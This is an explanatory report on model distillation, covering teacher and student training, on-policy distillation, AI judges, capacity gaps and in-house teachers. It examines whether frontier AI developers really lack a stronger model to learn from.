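# Whether frontier AI developers lack a stronger teacher to learn from

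## How one model teaches another, and the claim about the frontier

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The most capable models come from a few companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models at or near the highest general capability reached so far are called frontier models, whether or not the public can use them. Academic researchers mostly work with much smaller models, and one of the cheapest ways to improve a small model is to train it on a much stronger model's output. This is called distillation, with the strong model as the teacher and the small one as the student.

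The argument that frontier companies cannot learn from a stronger model, because none exists, is less secure than it looks. If it is right, these companies lack something that much published research takes for granted, and a safety method that works in a university might fail on the models that matter most. Explaining the argument's weakness requires some background in how developers train models.

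### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of documents and adjusts it at every position to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through the later stages of training, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

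Those later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps training the model to predict the next token, but on chosen prompts paired with good answers. To produce preference data, a person or a model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer can use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score $r$. Developers usually assume that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

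In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer earns a reward, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the answers that earned high rewards. The reward can come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from a verifier, a program that checks an answer against a fixed rule. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the classic order in 2022 by fine-tuning the model first, then training a reward model, then applying reinforcement learning.

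### Three ways for a model to teach

Somebody or something has to supply the answers, comparisons and scores. At first people did nearly all of this work, but a model can do it too.

In the simplest method, the developer collects prompts, has the teacher model answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the answers. The developer needs only the text, so this works even with a rival's model behind a paid interface. Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training that this is what most people now mean by "distillation".

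The older, technical meaning is narrower. There the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and the student learns to match them. The measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence. For a teacher distribution $q$ and a student distribution $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q(i)\,\log\frac{q(i)}{p(i)}.$$

Suppose only two tokens could come next, "yes" and "no". The teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student assigns 0.5 to each. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51 nats, so the direction matters. In either direction, the divergence is zero only when the teacher and student assign identical probabilities.

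Developers use the first direction when the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. Such text covers only the situations the teacher reaches, and the student soon reaches others when it writes on its own. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions that a novice will rarely reach. The alternative is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token, and training reduces the divergence in the second direction. In the example, a student that wrote "no" would receive $\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about −1.6, for that token, and one that wrote "yes" would receive about +0.6. A thousand-token answer yields a thousand such numbers, whereas a verifier would return one for the whole answer.

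Thinking Machines describes a small model that gets a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan wrong because it treats the question as arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. A much larger teacher's probabilities heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but barely penalized the wrong final answer, because by then it followed predictably from the preceding text. In practice, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, and usually needs both models to split text into tokens in the same way. Lambert gives this as part of the reason the method succeeds inside a single company's family of models.

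In the last method, the teacher picks the better of two answers from the student, or scores a single answer, and the developer trains on these verdicts. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) calls a model in this role a "critic" and reserves "teacher" for the model that writes answers. This report uses "teacher" for both, and "judge" for a model that scores answers where no exact check exists. The paper's distinction still matters, because one training recipe can take its answers from one model and its verdicts from another.

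### The claim, step by step

Put as an argument, the common assumption about the frontier runs like this:

1. No model more capable than the frontier model is available to its developer.
2. Only a more capable model can supply what distillation supplies.
3. So frontier developers must do without those benefits.
4. So alignment results that researchers obtained with a stronger teacher may not carry over to frontier developers.

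The benefits in question are better answers, token-by-token feedback, a better judge, trained-in conduct and low cost.

Researchers say plainly that frontier developers have no stronger model to learn from. Lambert writes, "At the absolute frontier there is no stronger model to distill from". *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says that distilling a larger model into a smaller one "fails at the frontier when no larger teacher exists". *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that strong teachers are "often unavailable" when the aim is to go beyond existing models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) describes how powerful models write training text for smaller ones, then asks who writes it for the powerful model.

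Writers more often report the second premise as conventional wisdom than state it as their own view. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe a common belief that improving a model takes data better than the model can already produce, which would mean that the available supervision limits its ability. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, point out that, on the conventional view, a developer whose best available teacher is last year's smaller model cannot use distillation.

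Not all of these people support the conclusion. Yu, Hübotter and Lambert each mention the missing teacher to introduce a method that doesn't need one, so they accept premise 1 and deny at least part of premise 2. Geng, Lu and Liu report the conventional view in order to argue against it.

Still, there is a good case for the argument. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, at least for the most capable model in existence, because any better model available would be the frontier model instead. Premise 2 has some mathematical support, since the divergence reaches zero only when student and teacher agree, so a student that copies a weaker teacher perfectly becomes as weak as the teacher. In practice, when Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers written by weaker models, its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1. A model also learns nothing from copying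 an identical twin, because the divergence is zero at every token from the start.

Scoring raises a related difficulty, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may not be able to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) starts from this difficulty and predicts that people will be able to supervise superhuman models only weakly. A later survey, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), likewise says that the supervisor in ordinary machine learning is a person or a stronger model, but that past a certain point the supervisor becomes weaker than the model it supervises.

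In the recipe for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, models with 70 billion or more parameters wrote many of the candidate answers to 271,000 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them for about $10,000. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Geng and colleagues say that this recipe relies on stronger models both to write answers and to judge them. A developer who wanted to apply it to its own best model would have to find another way to do both.

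Sharma and colleagues found that most of one popular method's apparent success came from the gap between the two models it learned from. The method fine-tuned a small model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on the preferences of the stronger GPT-4. The second stage brought large gains, in some cases raising the rate at which the model's answers beat a reference model's by more than ten percentage points. But when the researchers skipped that stage and fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4 instead, the result matched or beat the two-stage method on every base model they tried. GPT-4 also graded the final answers, which should, if anything, have favoured the two-stage method. A developer without such a gap between its teacher models should therefore expect less from the method.

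That supports step 4 only as a possibility. Many alignment results might not depend on the gap, and those would carry over even if steps 1 to 3 were sound.

### What "stronger" means

The argument is valid only if "more capable" means the same thing in both premises. In premise 1, it most naturally means more capable overall when both models work under the same conditions. Premise 2 depends on whether the teacher can give a useful signal on the task being taught, which a model might do without being more capable overall.

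Even the overall ranking of models depends on whether strength means size, amount of training or how well the model predicts text. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens scored 10.2, better than the 12.8 of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. And a model that is stronger by every measure can still be the worse teacher. For the small models in *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral found that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher in pretraining than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, though in post-training the students did benefit from the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1. Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today* that the best teacher in open projects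 that build reasoning data is also often an unexpected, smaller model.

A model can also be stronger at only one task. A copy of the frontier model with extra training in mathematics may be better than the original at mathematics and worse at most other things. The same model will also usually do better with an hour to work on a problem than with ten seconds, and it is unclear whether we should call the slower run a more capable model or the same model with more time.

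A model can teach an identical copy of itself if it has more information. If two copies get the same exam question but only one gets the answer key, that copy can write out a correct solution, tell which of the other's attempts are right, and assign different probabilities to the tokens where the other goes wrong. It can teach in all three ways, although its abilities have not changed. The argument fails for that question whether or not we count this copy as more capable. If we do, premise 1 is false whenever the developer has an answer key. If we don't, premise 2 is false, because a model of equal ability is doing the teaching.

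In a small example of the mechanism, Hübotter and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-8B for a Python function returning all numbers from 1 to $n$, and it wrote one that included $n$. When they showed the same model its answer with the comment "Don't include n.", the probabilities it gave to that answer dropped at the faulty part of the code and hardly changed elsewhere. Researchers call such extra material privileged information, meaning that the teacher sees it in training but the student will not have it in use. The teacher need not be bigger, "just better in context", according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

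The thought experiment has limits. Someone has to write the answer key, so a problem nobody has solved doesn't have one. A teacher who has the key may also still teach badly. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) describes extra context as a source of supervision that doesn't require a stronger model, but whose usefulness depends on the training objective and on how well the teacher and student fit.

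### Which premise each substitute would challenge

The phrase "the frontier model" makes premise 1 ambiguous in another way. Outsiders tend to mean the best model they can use, but a developer may have a better one that it hasn't released. Lambert writes in his textbook that laboratories often train a large internal model in order to make others. Premise 1 may therefore be false for a released model, though it is true by definition for the developer's best model until the next one is ready.

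The table groups possible substitutes for a stronger teacher by the premise each would challenge. In it, "more capable" means more capable overall under equal conditions.

| Substitute | Premise | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model kept in house, or a rival's model | 1 | The developer has a more capable model and can use it |
| The same model with more computation | 2 | Extra time makes an equal into a useful teacher |
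| The same model with more information | 2 | An answer key or a hint does so |
| Specialised, earlier or weaker models | 2 | Strength in one domain, or a well-chosen comparison, is enough |
| Verifiers and other checking tools | 2 | A program can replace a model's verdict |
| Paid human experts | 2 | People can still supply what the model lacks |

A reader who calls a model "more capable" whenever it does better on the task at hand can move the same-model and specialist rows to premise 1 without changing anything important. It does matter that premise 2 treats several benefits as one. A unit test can show a developer that a program is wrong, but it can't write a better one or identify which line to change.

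## What a stronger teacher gives a small academic model

A stronger teacher can help a small model in five ways. It can supply better answers, which the student would rarely produce by itself. It can give feedback on each token, whereas a verifier gives one score for the whole attempt. It can act as a better judge, catching errors that the student would miss. It can pass on conduct that its developer has already trained into it, such as refusals, tone and values. It can also keep costs low, partly because its existence proves that the target can be reached.

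Each of these advantages can occur without the others. A book of worked solutions contains better answers but can't comment on a student's own attempt. An editor may reliably pick the better of two novels without being able to write either. A model that is polite but poor at mathematics can still teach politeness, and a very small model can label a million answers very cheaply. But the best-known experiments measure several of these advantages at once, so it takes some work to tell which one produced the gain.

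### Distillation against reinforcement learning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher as with one. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained one by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. It fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, the fine-tuned copy scored 72.6% and the other 47.0%.

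Alibaba's Qwen team ran a similar test on a model with 8 billion parameters. As the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains, they first fine-tuned it on text from larger Qwen models. From that checkpoint (a saved state of the network) they trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming prompts. Distillation came out ahead on every benchmark and took about a tenth of the GPU hours. (One GPU hour is one graphics chip running for an hour.)

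| Test | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B student | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B student | Distillation (text) | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | – |
| Qwen3, 8B student | Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 55.6 | 42.0 | – |
| Qwen3, 8B student | Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
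| Qwen3, 8B student | On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Neither comparison counts the resources used to make the teacher. R1 has 671 billion parameters and went through long reinforcement learning. The students also scored below their teachers. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scores 79.8, and the two models that taught Qwen's small ones score 81.4 and 85.7. So these experiments show a way to approach, with fewer resources, a level that some model has already reached. DeepSeek's team concluded much the same, writing that going beyond human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

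In October 2025 Thinking Machines repeated the distillation half of Qwen's test. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from QwQ-32B, another Qwen reasoning model, which brought the score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. Thinking Machines estimated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. This would have taken about 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them.

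The two-million figure is an extrapolation, and the reinforcement learning result used for comparison came from Qwen's own report. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that distillation takes little compute than it is for the exact ratio. According to a footnote, the teacher was actually Qwen3-8B, chosen because it performed slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model, so teacher and student were the same size. They differed in the post-training that Qwen had given the teacher, which included distillation from larger models.

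### Better answers

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does now and then. DeepSeek's algorithm, called GRPO, samples a group of $G$ answers to each question and compares them with one another. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the algorithm adjusts the probability of its tokens in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

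DeepSeek sampled a group of 16 answers to each question. When all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens about 85% of the time ($0.99^{16}$) for a problem the model solves once in a hundred tries, and almost always for one it solves once in ten thousand.

When Qwen's developers trained models that handle images as well as text, they sampled 16 answers to each question from an early version of their best model and dropped the question if all 16 were wrong (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A stronger teacher, if they'd had one, could have written solutions to some of the dropped questions.

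The Qwen3 comparison offers some direct evidence that a teacher helps a student solve problems it couldn't solve before. The team gave each model 64 attempts at every AIME problem and measured the share it solved at least once. Reinforcement learning left that share unchanged, at 90.0% for the 2024 contest and 83.3% for 2025. Distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. But each contest has only 30 problems, so the gain is one extra problem per contest, which is weak support for the theory.

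A small model can improve substantially by training on a small number of a stronger model's answers. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on R1's solutions to 920 old AIME problems, with one solution per problem and about 15% of them wrong. The result outperformed models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, typically on tens of thousands of prompts. The 920 solutions probably didn't teach the model much new mathematics. The paper attributes the improvement to more flexible reasoning, which the base model presumably had the knowledge to use but rarely did.

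### Feedback on every token

If a model passes a test with probability $p$, a pass/fail mark carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit at most, when $p$ is a half, and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. An answer of 10,000 tokens earns no more than that. A teacher whose probabilities are available gives a target distribution at each of the 10,000 positions.

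Much of the teacher's feedback is redundant, since the student and teacher already agree at many positions. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most common version of on-policy distillation looks up the teacher's probability only for the token the student chose. Even so, the student learns where its answer went wrong, which it couldn't learn from a mark alone.

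An experiment by Thinking Machines isolates this advantage fairly well. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps, while distillation reached the same level in fewer than 10, with roughly 50 to 100 times less computation. The teacher and student were the same size, so size can't explain the speed-up. In a further run, the student trained on a single problem, writing 5,120 answers to it, and still approximately matched the teacher's AIME score.

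Someone still had to run the 70 steps of reinforcement learning first. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as a search for strategies that work, and distillation as a shortcut to a strategy that a search has already found. On that view, token-by-token feedback lets a frontier developer copy a discovery quickly, but only after the developer has made it.

Detailed feedback from the wrong teacher can make a model worse just as efficiently. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it using its own earlier version as the teacher. The model fell back almost exactly to its old performance. They also found that the feedback gets less reliable deeper into an answer, and that training becomes unstable at the late tokens first. This is a problem because the method is more appealing for longer answers.

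A good teacher also doesn't guarantee stable training. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), ordinary on-policy distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher collapsed midway through training on a set of logic puzzles. A modified version did not collapse, and the student ended up outperforming its teacher. The modified method also raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on the 2024 AIME from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates, while GRPO reached about 25% in the same number of updates.

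### A better judge

Sharma and colleagues traced most of one method's gains to the gap between GPT-3.5's answers and GPT-4's preferences. They also tested using the same model for both the demonstrations and the preferences. They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used 10% of them for fine-tuning and the rest for preferences. When GPT-4 filled both roles, the preference stage added little or nothing. The same was true for Anthropic's Claude.

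The researchers offer a toy model to explain this. It has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One simulated student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another writes 500,000 pairs of its own answers and learns from a judge that always picks the better one in each pair. The imitator ends up better, because the other student's pairs contain almost no excellent answers for the judge to pick. Even a perfect judge can't make up for that, at least until the student starts producing some good answers itself.

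The benefit of GPT-4's preferences also depended on which model was learning from them. Llama 7B gained little. Its win rate against a reference model was 45.0% when it trained on preferences over its own answers and 47.6% when it trained on preferences over answers from the stronger Mistral 7B. Mistral reached 68.5% even when it trained on preferences over Llama's answers.

A judge may not need to be large, either. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), preference labels from a model with 125 million parameters matched or beat human labels for training students of up to 13 billion parameters, and sometimes beat GPT-4's labels. These were general preferences between answers from old and rather weak models. A judge that small probably could not find the flaw in a hard proof.

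### Trained-in conduct

Thinking Machines gives the clearest example of a teacher that passes on behaviour and little else. Its researchers wanted an assistant with knowledge of the company's internal documents, so they trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on IF-eval, a test of following instructions, fell from 85% to 45%. Training on a mixture with 30% ordinary chat data instead gave 36% on the company questions and 79% on IF-eval. The researchers then trained this model on general chat prompts with the original Qwen3-8B as its teacher, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%. The teacher's own score on the company questions was half its student's, yet it restored most of the lost instruction-following without lowering the student's score on those questions.

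Qwen's small models learned from larger Qwen3 models to either reason at length or answer at once, depending on what the user asks for. The large models learned to switch between the two over two extra stages of training. The small models skipped those stages and learned from the large models' text and token probabilities instead.

Both examples concern how a model follows instructions. Refusals and values might transfer as easily, but these experiments don't test that. A student that imitates a teacher can also copy its style and confidence without its accuracy, a finding Thinking Machines cites from a 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues.

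Of the five advantages, this one probably matters most for interpreting alignment research. A university team that fine-tunes a model on answers from a company's well-behaved chatbot inherits the company's decisions about what to refuse and how to phrase refusals, without having to write them down. If the team then reports that its safety method works, the result may be partly due to the teacher. The company had to get the behaviour from somewhere else, such as human demonstrations or written principles.

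### Low cost

The student's developer saves GPU hours and also avoids repeating experiments that failed for the teacher's developer. An academic who fine-tunes on R1's answers, for example, doesn't have to repeat DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's team first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. They also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, but neither became part of the final recipe.

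The academic also knows that the goal is possible. If R1 scores about 80% on a test and the student stalls at 40%, the student may be too small or the training method may be poor, but R1's score shows that a language model can do the task. DeepSeek's team had no such assurance when its early runs failed. Those failures would have been a bad guide to what was possible, since a run on another 7-billion-parameter model, this one specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. A frontier developer whose training run stalls has to decide whether to keep paying for it without knowing if the goal can be reached.

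### What academic recipes borrow

In 2023 and 2024, academic training recipes used stronger models at nearly every step. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, contains several models' answers to each prompt, with scores from GPT-4. Zephyr, a small chat model from the same year, was trained first on dialogues written by GPT-3.5 and then on UltraFeedback. Sharma and colleagues describe the same split between writing and judging across the popular datasets of the time, and Tülu 3 still relied on stronger models for both in late 2024.

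*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented open recipe of 2025, which also uses stronger models, but at different steps. The paper reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find the best way to build training data for reasoning. In the final version, GPT-4o-mini picks out the hardest programming questions. GPT-4.1-mini answers the mathematics and science questions, and the researchers keep the questions that drew the longest responses. QwQ-32B then writes 16 answers to each selected question. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 1.2 million of these examples scored 53% on the 2025 AIME.

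This recipe drops the judge. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, including asking a GPT model to verify them, but none improved the results enough to justify the lost data, so they kept every answer. Their student model gets better answers at low cost, but no token-by-token feedback.

Academic work in 2026 still tends to use teachers much stronger than their students. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to teach Qwen3-8B. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) uses a range of teachers, including a later version of R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, for students such as a 14-billion-parameter base model. Anyone can download these teachers, so researchers can now read the probabilities they assign to tokens, which they couldn't do with GPT-4. Most projects that distil reasoning still train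 on text alone, partly because the teacher's and student's tokens don't match.

Some companies deliberately avoid outside teachers. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models", and the model scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. The company still distilled from its own models. According to Interconnects AI, it trained three specialists by reinforcement learning and then fine-tuned a single model on their text.

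### When the strongest model is not the best teacher

Guha and colleagues began with R1 as their teacher because that was standard practice, then compared it with QwQ-32B. R1 was stronger on several tests, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But QwQ-32B's students averaged 1.9 points higher than R1's when trained on programming questions and 2.6 points higher when trained on mathematics questions. The advantage wasn't uniform; for example, R1's students did better on science when trained on programming questions. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) likewise reports that students gained more from teachers that reason explicitly than from larger or more accurate teachers that don't.

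Researchers often explain such results by a capacity gap, the idea that a small network can't approximate a teacher whose capacity is too far beyond its own. As the teacher grows, the student first improves and then gets worse, a pattern that *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) calls "large teacher, poor student" and traces to earlier work on image models. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer didn't consistently benefit from larger teachers or longer reasoning. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) proposes a remedy, which is to train the teacher to write more like the student before it starts teaching.

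The gap may matter less in practice than these studies suggest. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran the *Small Models Struggle* experiments and added a missing baseline, the student's score before distillation. In most cases distillation had lowered that score whichever teacher was used, so the original experiments had largely compared how much harm each teacher did. The earlier study had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, so the student missed much of what the stronger one could teach.

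Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each teacher contribute its solutions to every problem it got right. With teachers of different sizes, signs of a capacity gap appeared on 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation helped, compared with 2 of 10 for teachers that differed in the length of their reasoning. But wherever one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. These were mostly single runs on small test sets. The researchers also found that the stronger teachers helped mainly because they solved more problems and so produced more training examples. Their reasoning on any given problem was not much more instructive. If that holds generally, a developer could get much of the same benefit from any other source of correct solutions.

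Li and colleagues suggest that a teacher's usefulness depends on what it has learned that the student hasn't. They distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter student from two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The first teacher had the same training as the student and differed only in size, and it helped little. The second was the first teacher after further reinforcement learning, and it helped a great deal. In another test, the teacher without the extra reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than a student but still made that student worse.

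This fits the success of Qwen's large teachers, which had gone through stages of reinforcement learning that the small models did not. It also means a developer can't assume that a bigger model trained on the same data in the same way will be a good teacher.

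## Larger models kept in house, and rivals' models

Premise 1, that no model more capable than the frontier model is available to its developer, is often false for the models that companies sell. A company can train a large model, use it to teach smaller ones and release only the students, perhaps because the large model costs too much to run or isn't finished. It is hard to say how often this happens, because companies seldom name the models they used as teachers.

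### Distilling a large model into a product

During pretraining, a student can learn from the document's next token and from the teacher's probabilities at the same time. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, combine the two in a single loss, the quantity that training reduces. At each position it is essentially

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\log p(x) \;-\; \lambda\sum_a q(a)\log p(a),$$

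where $x$ is the token that came next in the document, $p$ is the student's distribution, $q$ is the teacher's, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the teacher.

Suppose the document reads "She sat down on the couch". At the last word, the teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 0.7, "couch" 0.25 and "chair" 0.05, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss is $-\ln 0.3$, or about 1.20, and training pushes the student towards "couch" alone. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is about 0.87. Its minimum is about 0.75, reached when the student matches the teacher exactly, and the 0.12 above that minimum is the KL divergence. From one sentence, the student learns that "sofa" would have been likelier and "chair" possible, which it would otherwise need many documents to learn. Busbridge and colleagues found that giving the teacher all the weight worked about as well as the best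 mixture.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, storing all of the teacher's probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take $10^{17}$ numbers, or about 200,000 terabytes at two bytes each. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes keeping only $k$ probabilities at each position for the smaller models in the family. If $k$ were 50, the storage would shrink by a factor of roughly a thousand. The student loses the teacher's probabilities for very unlikely tokens, but Google judged the improvement in its smaller models to be well worth the storage still needed.

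Another option is to train the student while the teacher is still in training, as Meta did with Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a teacher, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters, and a student, Maverick, with 400 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for any one token: 288 billion parameters in Behemoth and 17 billion in Maverick. Meta calls the procedure codistillation. It spread the computation of Behemoth's predictions over the pretraining run for most of the text that Maverick learned from, and Meta had to run Behemoth separately only on text it added for the student. Meta also varied the balance between the document's token and the teacher's probabilities, so in effect $\lambda$ changed during training.

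The simplest method, and the one academics use, is to train the student on the teacher's text. A developer that owns the teacher can also use its probabilities or have it judge the student's answers. An in-house teacher can therefore supply better answers, token-by-token feedback, judgments of the student's work and examples of conduct. Whether it is also cheap depends on who pays to train it.

### When a teacher pays for itself

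Busbridge and colleagues count the cost in arithmetic operations. For a student with $N_S$ parameters that learns from $D_S$ tokens, and a teacher with $N_T$ parameters that learned from $D_T$ tokens, the total is roughly

$$6N_SD_S + 2N_TD_S + 6N_TD_T.$$

The first term is the computation for training the student, the second is for running the teacher over the student's text, and the third is for training the teacher. (The paper uses a more exact count for small models.) A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the computation, even before counting the teacher's own training. By the same rough formula, counting only the parameters in use, running Behemoth over a token takes between five and six times as much computation as training Maverick on it. Meta therefore had a strong reason to collect Behemoth's predictions during a run it was doing anyway.

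To find out when distillation is worthwhile, the researchers trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results. They compared distillation with ordinary pretraining using the same total compute. If the developer has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining gives the better model at every compute budget. The researchers point out that otherwise, training through a second model would be better than training directly on the data. If a teacher already exists, or will serve several students, distillation gives the better model until the student's compute budget passes a threshold, which is higher for larger students, and ordinary pretraining catches up given enough text.

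The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher and a large one that predict text equally well produce equally good students, but the large one takes more compute to run. When the compute budget has to cover the teacher as well as the student, the best teacher size increases with the budget until the teacher is slightly larger than the student, then levels off. The experiments also showed a capacity gap, in which students eventually did worse as their teachers improved.

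So a company that wants one model, as good as possible for its size, shouldn't build a teacher first. Frontier companies are seldom in that position, because they sell families of models at different prices and can use the largest one in their own research as well as for teaching. For students above 10 billion parameters and total computation above $10^{25}$ operations, the optimal split under the formula is about equal between training the teacher, running it and training the student. Frontier companies can realistically use that much computation, but the experiments used far less. The experiments also measured only how well models predict English web text, so they don't show whether a large teacher is worth the computation in post-training, where companies teach reasoning and conduct.

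### What companies say about their teachers

The best evidence of in-house distillation comes from developers who name both the teacher and the student. Meta names Behemoth as the teacher of Maverick, and credits distillation from Behemoth with making its two smaller Llama 4 models its best yet. It reports substantial improvements on tests but gives no figures, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of Maverick's ability came from Behemoth. Google's Gemini 2.5 report describes distillation for the models at Flash size and below, and Qwen and Mistral have described similar methods for their small models. In each case, the student was one of the cheaper models in its family.

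General statements suggest that the practice is common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier companies "routinely distill their own models" into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, said much the same in written testimony to the US Senate that April. Anthropic is in a position to know, at least about itself, but it names no models. Its statement is also about cheaper versions, so it doesn't show whether a company's most expensive product had a teacher too.

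Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, is more specific but still inconclusive. Published in July 2026, it says that the training data included synthetic data from unnamed "other models", and it ranks Opus 5 below another Claude model, Fable 5, overall. This doesn't show that Fable 5 produced any of that data, since a developer can also use small models to rewrite documents or older ones to draft conversations.

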